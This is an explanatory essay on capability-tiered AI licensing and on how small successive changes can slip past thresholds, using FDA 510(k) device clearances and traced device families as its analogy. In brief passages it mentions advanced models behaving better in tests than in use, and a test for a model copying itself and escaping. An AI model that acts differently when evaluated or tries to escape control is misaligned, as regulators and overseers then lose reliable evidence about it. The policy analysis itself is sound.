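# Tiered AI licensing by capability, and how to stop small changes slipping past the thresholds

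## What a tiered AI licence is, and why small changes are a problem for it

Under a tiered AI licence, a government permits companies to train or release AI models and imposes heavier duties on them as the models become more capable. A developer can get past a threshold in such a scheme through a series of small changes. For example, a regulator tests a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and refuses any model that scores above 50 unless the developer adds much stronger safeguards. The model scores 40 and the regulator approves it. The developer then changes it ten times. To avoid repeating the whole assessment, the regulator accepts each new version if it scores at most 2 points higher than the one before. Every change qualifies, so the model can reach 52 after the sixth change and 60 after the tenth. The regulator would have refused that last version if the developer had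 submitted it at the start.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is known in medical device regulation as "predicate creep". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI policy could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists it among the limitations of the FDA's system.

A *licence* here means official permission that a developer must obtain before it trains, releases or widely offers a model, and that the regulator can later withdraw. A *tier* is a band of models that carry the same duties, and a *threshold* is the measured point at which a model enters a higher tier (the 50 in the example). In a *full review*, the regulator assesses a model using evidence about that model, without relying on its resemblance to an earlier one. A recent US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), shows what tiers might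 look like. Federal agencies would set hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own required safeguards, much as the Department of Energy already sorts nuclear hazards into categories.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A *fine-tune* is a model made by training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, specialised dataset and with far less compute than the original took. A *successor model* is a later version or a new generation from the same developer. The ten changes in the example could have produced either fine-tunes or successor models.

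### Licences, disclosure and voluntary testing

Under a licence, a developer needs official approval before it can release a model. A disclosure duty requires the developer only to publish or report specified information, after which it can release the model without approval. AEI's think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws on the most powerful models in California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Voluntary testing goes further than disclosure in that outsiders examine the model before release, but only if the developer consents. The US government was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2026. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) listed among the open questions what would count as a frontier model and whether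 the framework was truly voluntary.

A power to block a model resembles a licence, and people often confuse the two. If officials do nothing, a developer may release a model under a blocking power but not under a licence, which requires the government's agreement first. A small change that nobody notices can therefore be released by default under a blocking power, whereas under a licence it can be released only if the rules treat the existing permission as covering the new version.

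### Who asked for an FDA for AI

People have compared AI regulation with drug regulation since at least 2017. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects the main examples, including Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms", which likened complex drugs to black-box algorithms and expected similar crises from both. The idea became more popular in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke licences, and models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape. Altman's proposal, one of the best-known early ones, therefore already tied the licence to capability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked the Senate for a safety review like the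 FDA's before widespread deployment. Markus Anderljung and co-authors proposed requiring a government licence to deploy frontier models widely, and possibly to develop them at all, so that the government could act before harm occurs. The Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions to one US government consultation that year that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration.

Opponents responded quickly, with Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson calling licensing a recipe for technological stagnation. The two research institutes were more sympathetic but reached different conclusions. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and recommended requiring approval for foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) just before they become widely available, with the burden of proof on the developer. The AI Now Institute took no position on whether a new agency should exist. It thought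 FDA-style review suited finished applications better than the models underneath them, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model will do.

That objection is serious against any promise to certify a model as safe in general, but weaker against a licence with a narrower purpose. A regulator can test whether a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon without foreseeing every use of it, and if the model does, the danger is present in every application built on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's reply to the objection is that leaving risks to downstream companies is too late if they have already spread.

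By late 2026 the proposals had become legislative drafts. In October, *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wanted an FDA-style approval system. Senate negotiators were already drafting a bill that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The fullest version, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, came in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, with approval required before release, that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

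### Testing joined to a veto

Most of these proposals use "FDA" as shorthand. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes the most careful attempt to define it, and calls the core of the FDA's method *approval regulation*. A regulator requires a firm to test its product before the firm may take some further step, such as selling it, and uses the resulting data to decide whether to allow that step. Testing and approval can each be required without the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results, but no approval depended on them. Many other rules restrict entry to a market without requiring any experiment.

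The two halves strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on how a firm runs its tests because the results determine whether the product reaches the market. The firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than its own. A firm that expects to introduce new products for years also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell add that the main expense of approval regulation is the testing before the decision, while the decision itself costs little. Any route that excuses a product from testing is therefore worth a lot of money, so a developer will want to describe its changes as minor. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a precedent in aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX, where the manufacturer underreported changes to avoid new costs such as retraining.

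### The conditions it needs

Drug regulation works as well as it does because of conditions that took most of a century to establish. Carpenter and Ezell describe these conditions and ask how far they hold for frontier AI.

The regulator has to know which firms to watch. Drug developers are usually easy to identify because new drugs are expensive to develop and companies must claim patents on them. The big AI developers are also well known, but cheaper training methods and improvements made after training may allow many smaller organisations to join them. Models are also often deployed by companies that didn't build them, and these companies may lack the staff, money and inside information to test a model properly.

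A tiered licence also needs tests that measure the risk. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. They have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can define it and estimate its probability from large trials. No such record exists for catastrophic harm from AI. Much AI testing is red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and red teams tend to look for faults they have already imagined. Similarly, bank stress tests before 2008 did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Advanced models may also learn to behave better in tests than in use.

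The regulator also has to be able to see that testing and development are happening. In the United States, a drug under study must have a registered status with the FDA, and hospitals, funders and insurers also leave traces of the work. Even so, enforcement is imperfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. AI developers can do nearly all their testing in private. Large training runs are easier to spot because they need huge data centres, whose owners can see them. A fine-tune uses far less compute, so it is much harder to spot.

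An unreleased AI model can also do harm if someone steals and uses it, whereas a failed drug sits on a shelf and harms nobody. Some proposals would therefore require permission before training as well as before release.

### What counts as a new unit

The remaining condition is that everyone can tell what is being regulated. For drugs, it is the molecule, which has legal categories such as "New Molecular Entity" and is the same in the thousandth pill as in the first. The AI Now Institute contrasts drugs, which are fixed objects, with AI systems, many of which are inherently variable.

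Carpenter and Ezell describe two problems. After a model is approved, people all along the supply chain can alter its risk by fine-tuning it or by placing it inside "scaffolding", surrounding software that, for instance, gives it tools or lets it work through long tasks. Scaffolding can alter the risk without changing the model itself. A developer can also train a model from scratch with much the same design and data as an existing one, and that model might not count as new for the purposes of regulation. A new training run or a new name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model counts as a new unit.

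The unit also affects how evidence accumulates. Reports from thousands of patients with the same hip implant are all evidence about that implant, but an incident involving the third version of a model may or may not be evidence about the seventh.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions, and perhaps above all the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, to be worse obstacles than defining a new unit. For a licence that has to hold through many versions of a model, though, there is a good case for putting the definition first, because it determines which models reach the regulator. Better science can improve the tests and a bigger budget can pay for more inspectors, but both help only with those models. In one situation that Carpenter and Ezell sketch, a regulator decides with full information about the original model but never sees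 the modified one.

Neither of the simple definitions works. If every change makes a new unit, the regulator will have too many to assess, since developers update their systems all the time. If no change does, an approval given at 40 covers a model at 60. A definition in between needs a way to measure change and a version to measure it from. The previous version is the obvious choice because it is the most recent and the most similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that significant changes could trigger extra safety checks, such as outside audits or red teaming. That is sensible, but it would not have triggered checks in the opening example, where no single change was significant.

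Making the permitted step smaller doesn't help much either. A rule that allows a gain of *d* points at each step allows *n* × *d* points after *n* steps, so a model that starts *m* points below the threshold can reach it in *m*/*d* steps. In the example, that is 10/2, or five steps, and the sixth change carries the model over the threshold. Cutting the allowance from 2 points to 1 delays the crossing until the eleventh change, which may be a very short delay if updates are frequent.

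### Two kinds of drift

The threshold can also move while the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 55 and the threshold for the higher tier is 50. Over several years, the regulator raises the threshold to 52, then 54, then 56, each time for a respectable reason. For example, a rival's model at that level may have caused no trouble, or a new version of the test may seem too strict. The original model is now in the lower tier, with lighter duties, even though it is as dangerous as before.

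Regulators will sometimes need to move a threshold, because the first ones will rest on little evidence and some will turn out too low or too high. The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that any regulator must be able to change which models belong in which tier, and to do so promptly as the relevant measures shift. The danger is that thresholds, like models, can change through a series of steps that each look reasonable compared with the last, without anyone assessing the total change.

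An inspector can detect drift in the model by running the same test on the approved version and the current one and comparing the scores. Testing the model won't reveal drift in the threshold, because the model's score stays the same, so the inspector also needs a dated record of what the threshold used to be and why it changed. If both drift at once, the model can pass every annual check. For example, its score could rise from 40 to 60 while the threshold rises from 50 to 62, with the score always below the threshold. A cap on how far a developer may take its model from the last fully reviewed version would stop the model's drift but not the threshold's, because the regulator moves the threshold.

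## How US medical devices are cleared by comparison with older ones

Most of the medical devices that the FDA reviews before sale reach the US market because they resemble a device that is already legal to sell. The manufacturer names the earlier device, called the *predicate*, and the FDA clears the new one if it finds the two *substantially equivalent*. The process is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify the FDA before they start selling.

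The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) cites a government count of about 50,000 devices that manufacturers had listed with the FDA by 2007. About 31% had entered the market through 510(k), and only 1% through *premarket approval*, the full review for high-risk devices. Another 1% went through smaller programmes, and the remaining 67% needed no review before sale.

### The 1976 law

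Congress created this system with the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on May 28, 1976. The FDA had to sort every type of device then on sale into one of three classes, according to how much regulation each type needed.

Class I covers simple products such as dental drills and patient scales. Their manufacturers must follow *general controls*, which require them to register their factories, list and label their products, follow good manufacturing practice, and report deaths and serious injuries. Class II covers devices for which general controls are not enough but the FDA knows enough to write extra requirements. In 1976 these were to be performance standards. Since 1990 they have been *special controls*, a broader category that includes patient registries and testing guidelines. Class III covers devices that support life, are very important to health or may carry an unreasonable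 risk, and for which the FDA knows too little to write adequate special controls. They normally need premarket approval. A device's class therefore depends on existing knowledge as well as on risk. Kessler and Phillips (2010) make this point in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, against the common description of the system as purely risk-based.

Most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from 510(k), and the FDA is still exempting more. In June 2026 it stopped requiring 510(k)s for thirteen product codes, which mostly cover well-understood, low-risk technologies, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *FDA to Drop 510(k) Requirements for Certain Low-Risk Devices* (2026).

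Devices already on sale in 1976 stayed on sale. The FDA grouped them into generic types, such as surgical mesh, and asked 16 panels of experts which class each type belonged in, which led to more than 1,700 classification regulations. Because the panels didn't assess individual products, a company with an existing class I or II product never had to prove that it was safe. Even existing class III devices could stay on the market until the FDA formally called for premarket approval applications. Testing everything at once would have been a huge task, and hospitals needed the products in the meantime. But these devices became the first predicates, even though nobody had ever properly assessed some of them.

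Congress set the opposite presumption for new devices. Any device introduced after May 28, 1976 goes into class III automatically unless the FDA reclassifies it or the manufacturer can show that it is equivalent to a suitable existing device. Kessler and Phillips explain that Congress meant 510(k) mainly to sort new devices into classes. A new suture, for example, would join the other sutures in class II, and having to meet their performance standard would keep it safe.

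The FDA could not produce the standards, and it lacked the staff to put large numbers of new devices through premarket approval. So it interpreted "substantial equivalence", which Congress had left undefined, broadly enough to clear most new devices, and it required more performance data to make up for the missing standards. It also let manufacturers use recently cleared devices as predicates, a practice known as piggybacking. By 1989, according to the Institute of Medicine, the agency was worried that a court might reject this interpretation. It asked Congress to endorse the interpretation, and Congress did so in 1990.

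### A 510(k) review, decision by decision

A manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device, and can't sell it until the FDA clears it. The review follows a flowchart in the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). One of the agency's examples is a knee implant with a new coating, X. Knee implants with coatings A, B and C are already on the market, and so is a hip implant with coating X. The manufacturer chooses the knee implant with coating A as its predicate.

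The reviewer first checks that the predicate is legally marketed. It can be a device from before May 1976 that doesn't need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has moved down from class III, or a device that the FDA has cleared through 510(k). The manufacturer chooses the predicate, which need not be recent or still on sale. The FDA estimated in 2010 that 29% of cleared devices had never reached the market or had since left it. All of these could still serve as predicates, according to the Institute of Medicine. The law excludes only devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded.

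The two devices must then have the same *intended use*, meaning the same general purpose. This is broader than *indications for use*, which are the particular conditions and patients the device is for. A plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at its ends have different indications but the same intended use, fixing broken long bones. A new indication counts as a new intended use only if it raises safety or effectiveness issues that a comparison with the predicate can't settle. For example, the FDA had cleared a surgical device for destroying heart tissue, and its manufacturer wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation. The FDA considered this a new intended use because the treatment requires long lines of damage across the heart, which adds risks, and judging whether it works requires a study of patients' outcomes. Only about 10% of the FDA's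 refusals rest on a new intended use.

The knee implants pass this test, so the reviewer compares their technology. If it is the same, the devices are substantially equivalent. Coating X is chemically different from coating A, so the reviewer must also ask whether the difference raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness". It doesn't, because both coatings raise the same questions: whether the body tolerates the material and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone. A laser that dissects embryos would raise different questions if its predicate was a mechanical tool, because its heat could harm the embryo and the mechanical tool produced none.

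If the technology has changed, the comparison should most obviously fail at this decision, but the FDA acknowledges that it rarely refuses a device here. Part of the reason is how it frames the test. According to Kessler and Phillips, reviewers look for new *types* of question, so a new material usually passes if earlier materials raised the same general sort of question.

Finally, the FDA decides whether the proposed test methods are acceptable and whether the results show equivalence. The manufacturer of the knee implant may borrow methods from the hip implant with coating X. The FDA calls the hip a *reference device*, which can support the testing but can't replace the predicate in the earlier decisions. Reviewers start with a description of the device. If that isn't enough, they ask for laboratory tests, then for animal or biocompatibility studies, and last for clinical data. In 2014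 the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k)s. By law, the agency may request only the minimum information needed to decide on equivalence.

A manufacturer whose data fall short can file again with better data, but more data won't help if the device has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises different safety questions, because the device is then in class III. In fiscal year 2007, the FDA's main device office made 3,052 decisions on 510(k)s. It found 87% of the devices equivalent and 3% not equivalent, and most of the rest were withdrawn or deleted.

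The 2014 flowchart still lacks several planned additions. In September 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance on choosing predicates, using clinical data and testing implants, according to Citeline's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents In Ongoing Effort To Improve 510(k) Submissions*. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed all three topics as "under construction".

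### Premarket approval and De Novo

In premarket approval, the FDA asks whether the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, while in a 510(k) review it asks whether the device is equivalent to another one, "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed", in the words of the Institute of Medicine. An applicant for premarket approval must supply evidence about its own device and can't rely on a competitor's confidential data. The FDA also inspects the applicant's factory before the device goes on sale.

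In the 1980s, the FDA refused to treat shock-wave machines for breaking up kidney stones as equivalent to older stone-crushing devices, which were steel jaws that a doctor inserted into the bladder. It required premarket approval for the new machines, with clinical studies, and moved them down to class II once there was enough public experience of their use.

Full review doesn't guarantee safety either. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade were later subject to serious recalls, according to a JAMA study described in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The recalled devices had no consistent features that could have identified them in advance. The figure doesn't show whether 510(k) devices do better or worse, but it is a reason to monitor products after sale whichever route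 they took.

Until 1997, a new kind of device with no predicate faced premarket approval even if its risk was modest, unless the FDA agreed to reclassify it. Congress then created the *De Novo* route, which lets the FDA place such a device in class I or II. At first a manufacturer could apply only after the FDA had refused its 510(k), but since 2012 it has been able to apply directly. One early example was OVA1, a blood test that helps doctors judge whether a pelvic mass is likely to be malignant. The FDA created a new class II device type for it, with special controls that included prescription-only sale and boxed warnings.

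Only the first device of a type goes through De Novo. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the decision sets the rules for the whole type, and later devices can use 510(k). Several types of medical imaging AI entered the market this way. A De Novo decision gives later comparisons a better starting point than many 1976 devices did, because the FDA has assessed the first device on its own evidence and written requirements for the type. But it also starts a new chain, in which the tenth device may be equivalent only to the ninth.

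### When a manufacturer changes its own device

A cleared device rarely stays the same for long, because suppliers change, manufacturers find cheaper production methods and competitors add features. Regulations require the manufacturer to file a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change to its intended use. The manufacturer is the first to decide whether a change meets that test.

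The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) explains when a changed device needs a new filing. A change meant to make the device significantly safer or more effective probably needs one, because significant effects count whether they are good or bad. For other changes, the manufacturer assesses whether there are new risks or significant changes to existing ones. If it finds none, it repeats its routine tests and reconsiders if the results are unexpected. Some changes need a filing in only one direction. For example, relabelling a single-use device as reusable usually needs one, but the reverse does not.

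If the manufacturer decides not to file, it records its reasons and can go ahead. FDA inspectors may ask for these records, which since February 2026 have come under a quality rule based on the international standard ISO 13485. But they may not ask for some time. Kessler and Phillips reported in 2010 that the agency aimed to inspect the factories of class I and II manufacturers every two years but actually did so every five to seven.

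The 2017 guidance includes a rule to stop small changes from accumulating unreviewed. Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it should compare the result with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), and file a new 510(k) when the combined effect of all the changes since then becomes significant. This is better than comparing each version with the one before. It resembles the cap on total change that an AI regulator might want, except that the baseline moves forward with every clearance.

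The FDA covers software changes in separate guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). Under the draft version, as described in RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications*, a security update with no other effect would usually count as minor. A change that could create a hazardous situation or affect the device's clinical functioning would probably need a filing. The FDA can also authorise planned changes in advance for some devices, including AI ones.

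In 2011 the FDA tried to tighten these rules by issuing a draft to replace its 1997 guidance. Manufacturers objected that it would greatly increase the number of filings, and the following year Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law, according to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017). When the FDA replaced the 1997 guidance in 2017, it said it did not intend to change policy significantly.

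If a change does need a filing, the manufacturer may be able to use a *Special 510(k)*, which the FDA generally reviews within 30 days. Under the FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019), the company must be changing its own device. The change must also either need no performance data or have well-established test methods, with results that a reviewer can judge from a summary or risk analysis without seeing complete test reports. Before 2019, the route was closed to changes that affected the intended use or altered the device's "fundamental scientific technology." The FDA now accepts some changes to the indications for use, and eligibility depends on whether good methods exist for evaluating the change, not on whether it alters the fundamental technology. A fairly large change can therefore qualify if it is easy to test.

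### The case for clearing by comparison

In a paper for an Institute of Medicine workshop, Kessler and Phillips defend the system but admit that its central terms are vague. Their main argument is that the FDA has never had the resources to put every new device through premarket approval, and that requiring extensive human trials of every new material would overwhelm it. Comparing a new device with an older one lets reviewers concentrate on what has changed.

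Comparison also lets the FDA reuse knowledge. In 2007 it approved Tepha's novel absorbable suture material through De Novo, and it could draw on that work when Tepha wanted to make surgical mesh from the same material. In premarket approval, reviewers generally can't use one company's data to assess another's product, so companies may have to repeat studies whose answers the FDA already knows. Kessler and Phillips consider learning from precedent the 510(k) system's greatest source of efficiency. They also deny that the FDA clears everything, because the 3% refusal rate leaves out companies that withdraw when they can't produce the data reviewers want.

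Since 1990, the law has required only that a device with different technology be "as safe and effective as" a legally marketed one, so a better device can still count as equivalent. A rule that required identical performance would penalize manufacturers for making safer devices. Congress expected standards to rise gradually as the devices on the market improved.

These are good reasons for allowing some comparison, and an AI regulator facing frequent updates would also need to avoid repeating work. The argument about improvement is the weakest. Manufacturers don't have to choose the best predicate, so a device inferior to the current state of the art can still enter by comparison with an old one, as the Institute of Medicine points out. When Kessler and Phillips wrote, European regulators didn't use predicates. They required each product to satisfy a set of essential principles by itself,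 in light of the current state of the art. The FDA has since added an optional route that relies on agreed technical standards instead of direct comparison with a predicate, and a device that has to meet a fixed standard can't gradually depart from it through a series of comparisons. Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* reports that the FDA did this despite objections from industry.

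### Where change can accumulate

A chain of comparisons prevents safety from declining only if the tests can detect any loss of safety at each link. If device C really is at least as safe as B, and B is at least as safe as A, then C is at least as safe as A, and the same holds for longer chains. But suppose the tests can't detect a rise of one percentage point in the failure rate. Starting from a device that fails in 2% of patients, five devices in a row could each be one point worse than their predicate and still pass, and the last would fail in 7% of patients. The AI regulator in the opening example openly allowed 2 points of change per version. In a 510(k), the allowance is unstated and comes from the imprecision of the tests, most of which don't involve patients. The comparisons also don't show whether A was safe.

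The chain exists because any device can become a predicate as soon as it is cleared, and the law doesn't require a comparison between the newest device and the original. Manufacturers soon learned that they were more likely to get clearance by citing a recent, similar device. By 2010, according to Kessler and Phillips, comparisons with pre-1976 devices were unusual.

A manufacturer can also introduce change by combining features from several predicates. In one of the FDA's examples, a new dialysis catheter has an external section like that of predicate A and a tip like that of predicate B. The combination may be new even though each feature has a precedent. The FDA limits this by requiring the manufacturer to rely on a single predicate for the decisions on both intended use and technology. It rejects *split predicates*, where a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology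 from another that has a different use. The Institute of Medicine reports that manufacturers had used split predicates for a variety of devices. It also cites an internal FDA analysis that found more adverse-event reports, on average, for devices whose filings cited more than five predicates. This is a reason for concern but weak evidence about the cause, since complicated devices may both need more predicates and go wrong more often.

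A broad reading of intended use also lets a device's purpose change gradually. The FDA treats tattoo removal as part of the general purpose of surgical lasers, which is to cut, destroy or vaporise soft tissue. As diagnostic tests moved from hospital laboratories to doctors' offices and then into the home, the FDA asked at each stage for data on whether the test worked in the new setting, but didn't treat the setting as a new intended use. The agency must also judge intended use mainly from the manufacturer's proposed label. Several companies obtained clearance for bile duct stents and then promoted them for blood vessels, a use that required premarket approval, until the FDA took action against them.

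Finally, manufacturers make some changes without ever filing them. The 2017 guidance limits the combined effect of these changes only until the next clearance. A company can make a series of changes that together stay just below the filing threshold, then file for one more. Once the FDA clears the result, all the earlier changes become part of the new baseline, and later changes are compared with that. The FDA asks the company to describe earlier unfiled changes in the new 510(k), but only those affecting features that the first filing would have covered. It wouldn't expect the company to report new resistors on a circuit board, for example. That is sensible for most resistors, but it means that part of the new baseline has changed without any reviewer seeing it.

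An agency with good records of each device's predecessors could at least measure the total change. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA's data systems were too poor to trace the decisions behind a current device back to 1976. Outside researchers have had to reconstruct the chains of predecessors for products such as hip implants, surgical mesh and surgical robots.

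## What traced families of devices show

For most devices it clears, the FDA publishes the immediate predicates but not the predicates of those predicates. To trace a whole family, a researcher has to open the summary of one clearance, note the predicates listed there, open their summaries, and repeat this until the records run out.

### Surgical mesh

Surgeons implant mesh to support weak tissue, for example around a hernia. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between January 2013 and December 2015. They found 771 links from a device to a predicate, leading to 400 different earlier devices. The links outnumber the devices because many meshes share ancestors.

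Three of the 77 meshes named no predicate. The other 74 usually named one and never more than seven, so each filing looked like a simple comparison. But the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. All 74 descend from 23 devices that entered the market before 1990, and those 23 descend from six that were on sale before the 1976 law. One of the six, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants.

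Zargar and Carr could trace only 52 of the 74 meshes (70%) back to a device from before 1976, though they expect that complete records would take all of them back that far. In 128 cases they could not find a device's predicates, because the FDA's website had no summary (106 cases) or had one that didn't list them (22 cases). Their abstract states that 97% of the devices descend from the six original meshes, but this figure seems to come from adding up the descendants of each of the six, which makes 387, and dividing by 400. That sum would count twice any mesh descended from two of the six, so 52 of 74 is the safer figure.

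The most influential ancestors had little public evidence behind them. Eleven devices each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, six later ones had no public summary, and the other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving the results. None of the eleven had public clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders can't check.

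Manufacturers later recalled three of the 400 ancestors because flaws in their design or materials had caused serious, irreversible injuries. By then the three had been on sale for three to five years, long enough for other devices to descend from them. Of the 74 new meshes, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the recalled devices, and five from all three. On average the recalled ancestor was three generations back, so someone who checked only the predicate named in the filing would usually have missed it.

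Zargar and Carr did not establish that the 12 meshes shared the flaws. A mesh can use the same fabric as a recalled product without having the part that failed. But because nobody publishes the full family, a surgeon who hears of a recall cannot easily find out which other meshes to examine more closely.

### A hip implant built from familiar features

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip replacement made by DePuy in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. DePuy had not run a clinical study. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the device back through 95 others, including 52 different cups, over more than five decades.

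In DePuy's own filings, each step looked modest. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) covers the original ASR, which had a one-piece metal cup and metal heads of 39 to 55 millimetres. It lists the predicates as DePuy's Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups, competitor Wright Medical's metal-on-metal system, and an older DePuy product called Ultima. The Ultima supplied some of the sleeves that join the head to the stem in the thigh bone. For everything else, the summary claims a general similarity in design, materials and use.

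The 2008 filing (Innolitics, *K080991 · DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc*) added heads of 57 to 63 millimetres and matching cups. It lists seven predicates, including the 2005 cup, the larger sizes of the Wright Medical system, two sets of sleeves and two stems. DePuy wrote that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes" and that the device raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

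According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), Ardaugh and his co-authors found that the ASR XL's clearance rested on three features: the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head. Each feature resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The ASR XL's claim to equivalence went back through a long series of comparisons to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

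The ASR XL itself also had a poor record of revision, meaning further surgery to repair or replace an implant. The Australian joint registry first reported high revision rates for the ASR family in 2007, the year before the US clearance, according to a timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British media coverage. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

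Individual hospitals found higher rates. In *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, Jin, Ran and colleagues (2019) followed 74 patients in China for an average of about seven years, and 18 needed revision. *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD* reports on 225 large-headed ASR hips, of which surgeons revised 84. In 73 of those 84, the patient had reacted badly to metal debris from the joint. These patients went through a screening programme, which tends to uncover more failures, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the registry's. But the study also found that implant diameter independently affected the risk of such a reaction, which makes the extra sizes in the 2008 filing look less like a formality.

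Ardaugh and his co-authors believe a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because the higher revision rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. Requiring premarket approval might not have been enough by itself, because even this route doesn't always involve randomised trials, as Rita Redberg, the senior author, warned (UCSF, 2013).

The FDA's delay in requiring premarket approval also contributed to this case. Metal-on-metal hips were one of the older class III types for which the agency had not yet set that requirement. In 1990 Congress had told it to schedule the change for every type that was to stay in class III, but 19 types were still going through 510(k) at the end of 2012. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review of the research, cites a government audit which found that the FDA cleared 228 class III devices through 510(k) between 2003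 and 2007. The hip therefore shows what can go wrong when a device combines familiar features in a new way and a regulator leaves a temporary exemption open for decades.

### Surgical robots, laboratory tests and AI software

The da Vinci Si, which the FDA cleared in February 2009, is a robot that holds and moves surgical instruments under a surgeon's control. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, used it to try out a quicker way of finding large changes in a family of devices. The FDA gives each device a product code that reflects its technology and intended use. A new code along a chain may mark an important change, which a researcher can find without comparing every technical detail.

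The trace contains 50 different devices with 15 product codes. The same devices recur along different paths, so the full map has 2,618 entries. The oldest device is a 1981 machine for freezing tissue. Others include forceps, ultrasonic cutters, laparoscopes and a surgical sponge, which served as a predicate for the instruments of an early machine from the same company.

Most links were small steps, but Lefkovich and Rothenberg also found "leap" devices, which combine the functions of several well-understood products into a new type of device. They think a company could prepare for a leap by first getting clearance for "step" devices that it needs more as predicates than as products, but they have no evidence of what any company intended. A weakness of their method is that the FDA or the manufacturer may have changed a code for administrative reasons.

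The robot's record gives little sign that the leap was dangerous. Lefkovich and Rothenberg note that the da Vinci had been on the market for over 15 years without a major recall. Their table does list 24 class II recalls for the Si. (Recall classes run the opposite way to device classes. A class I recall is the most serious and involves a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, while class II is moderate.)

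A family can also change a lot in a few steps. Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, describe a chain of three products. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS, a system that tests for illegal drugs. In 2005 it cleared the BioPlex 2200 software, which helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders, as equivalent to the Remedi. In 2008 it cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test as equivalent to the BioPlex. The Pathwork test compares gene activity in a tumour with the patterns of 15 common tumours to suggest where the cancer began. A drug test became the basis for a cancer test in two comparisons because all three products use a computer to match a sample against a database.

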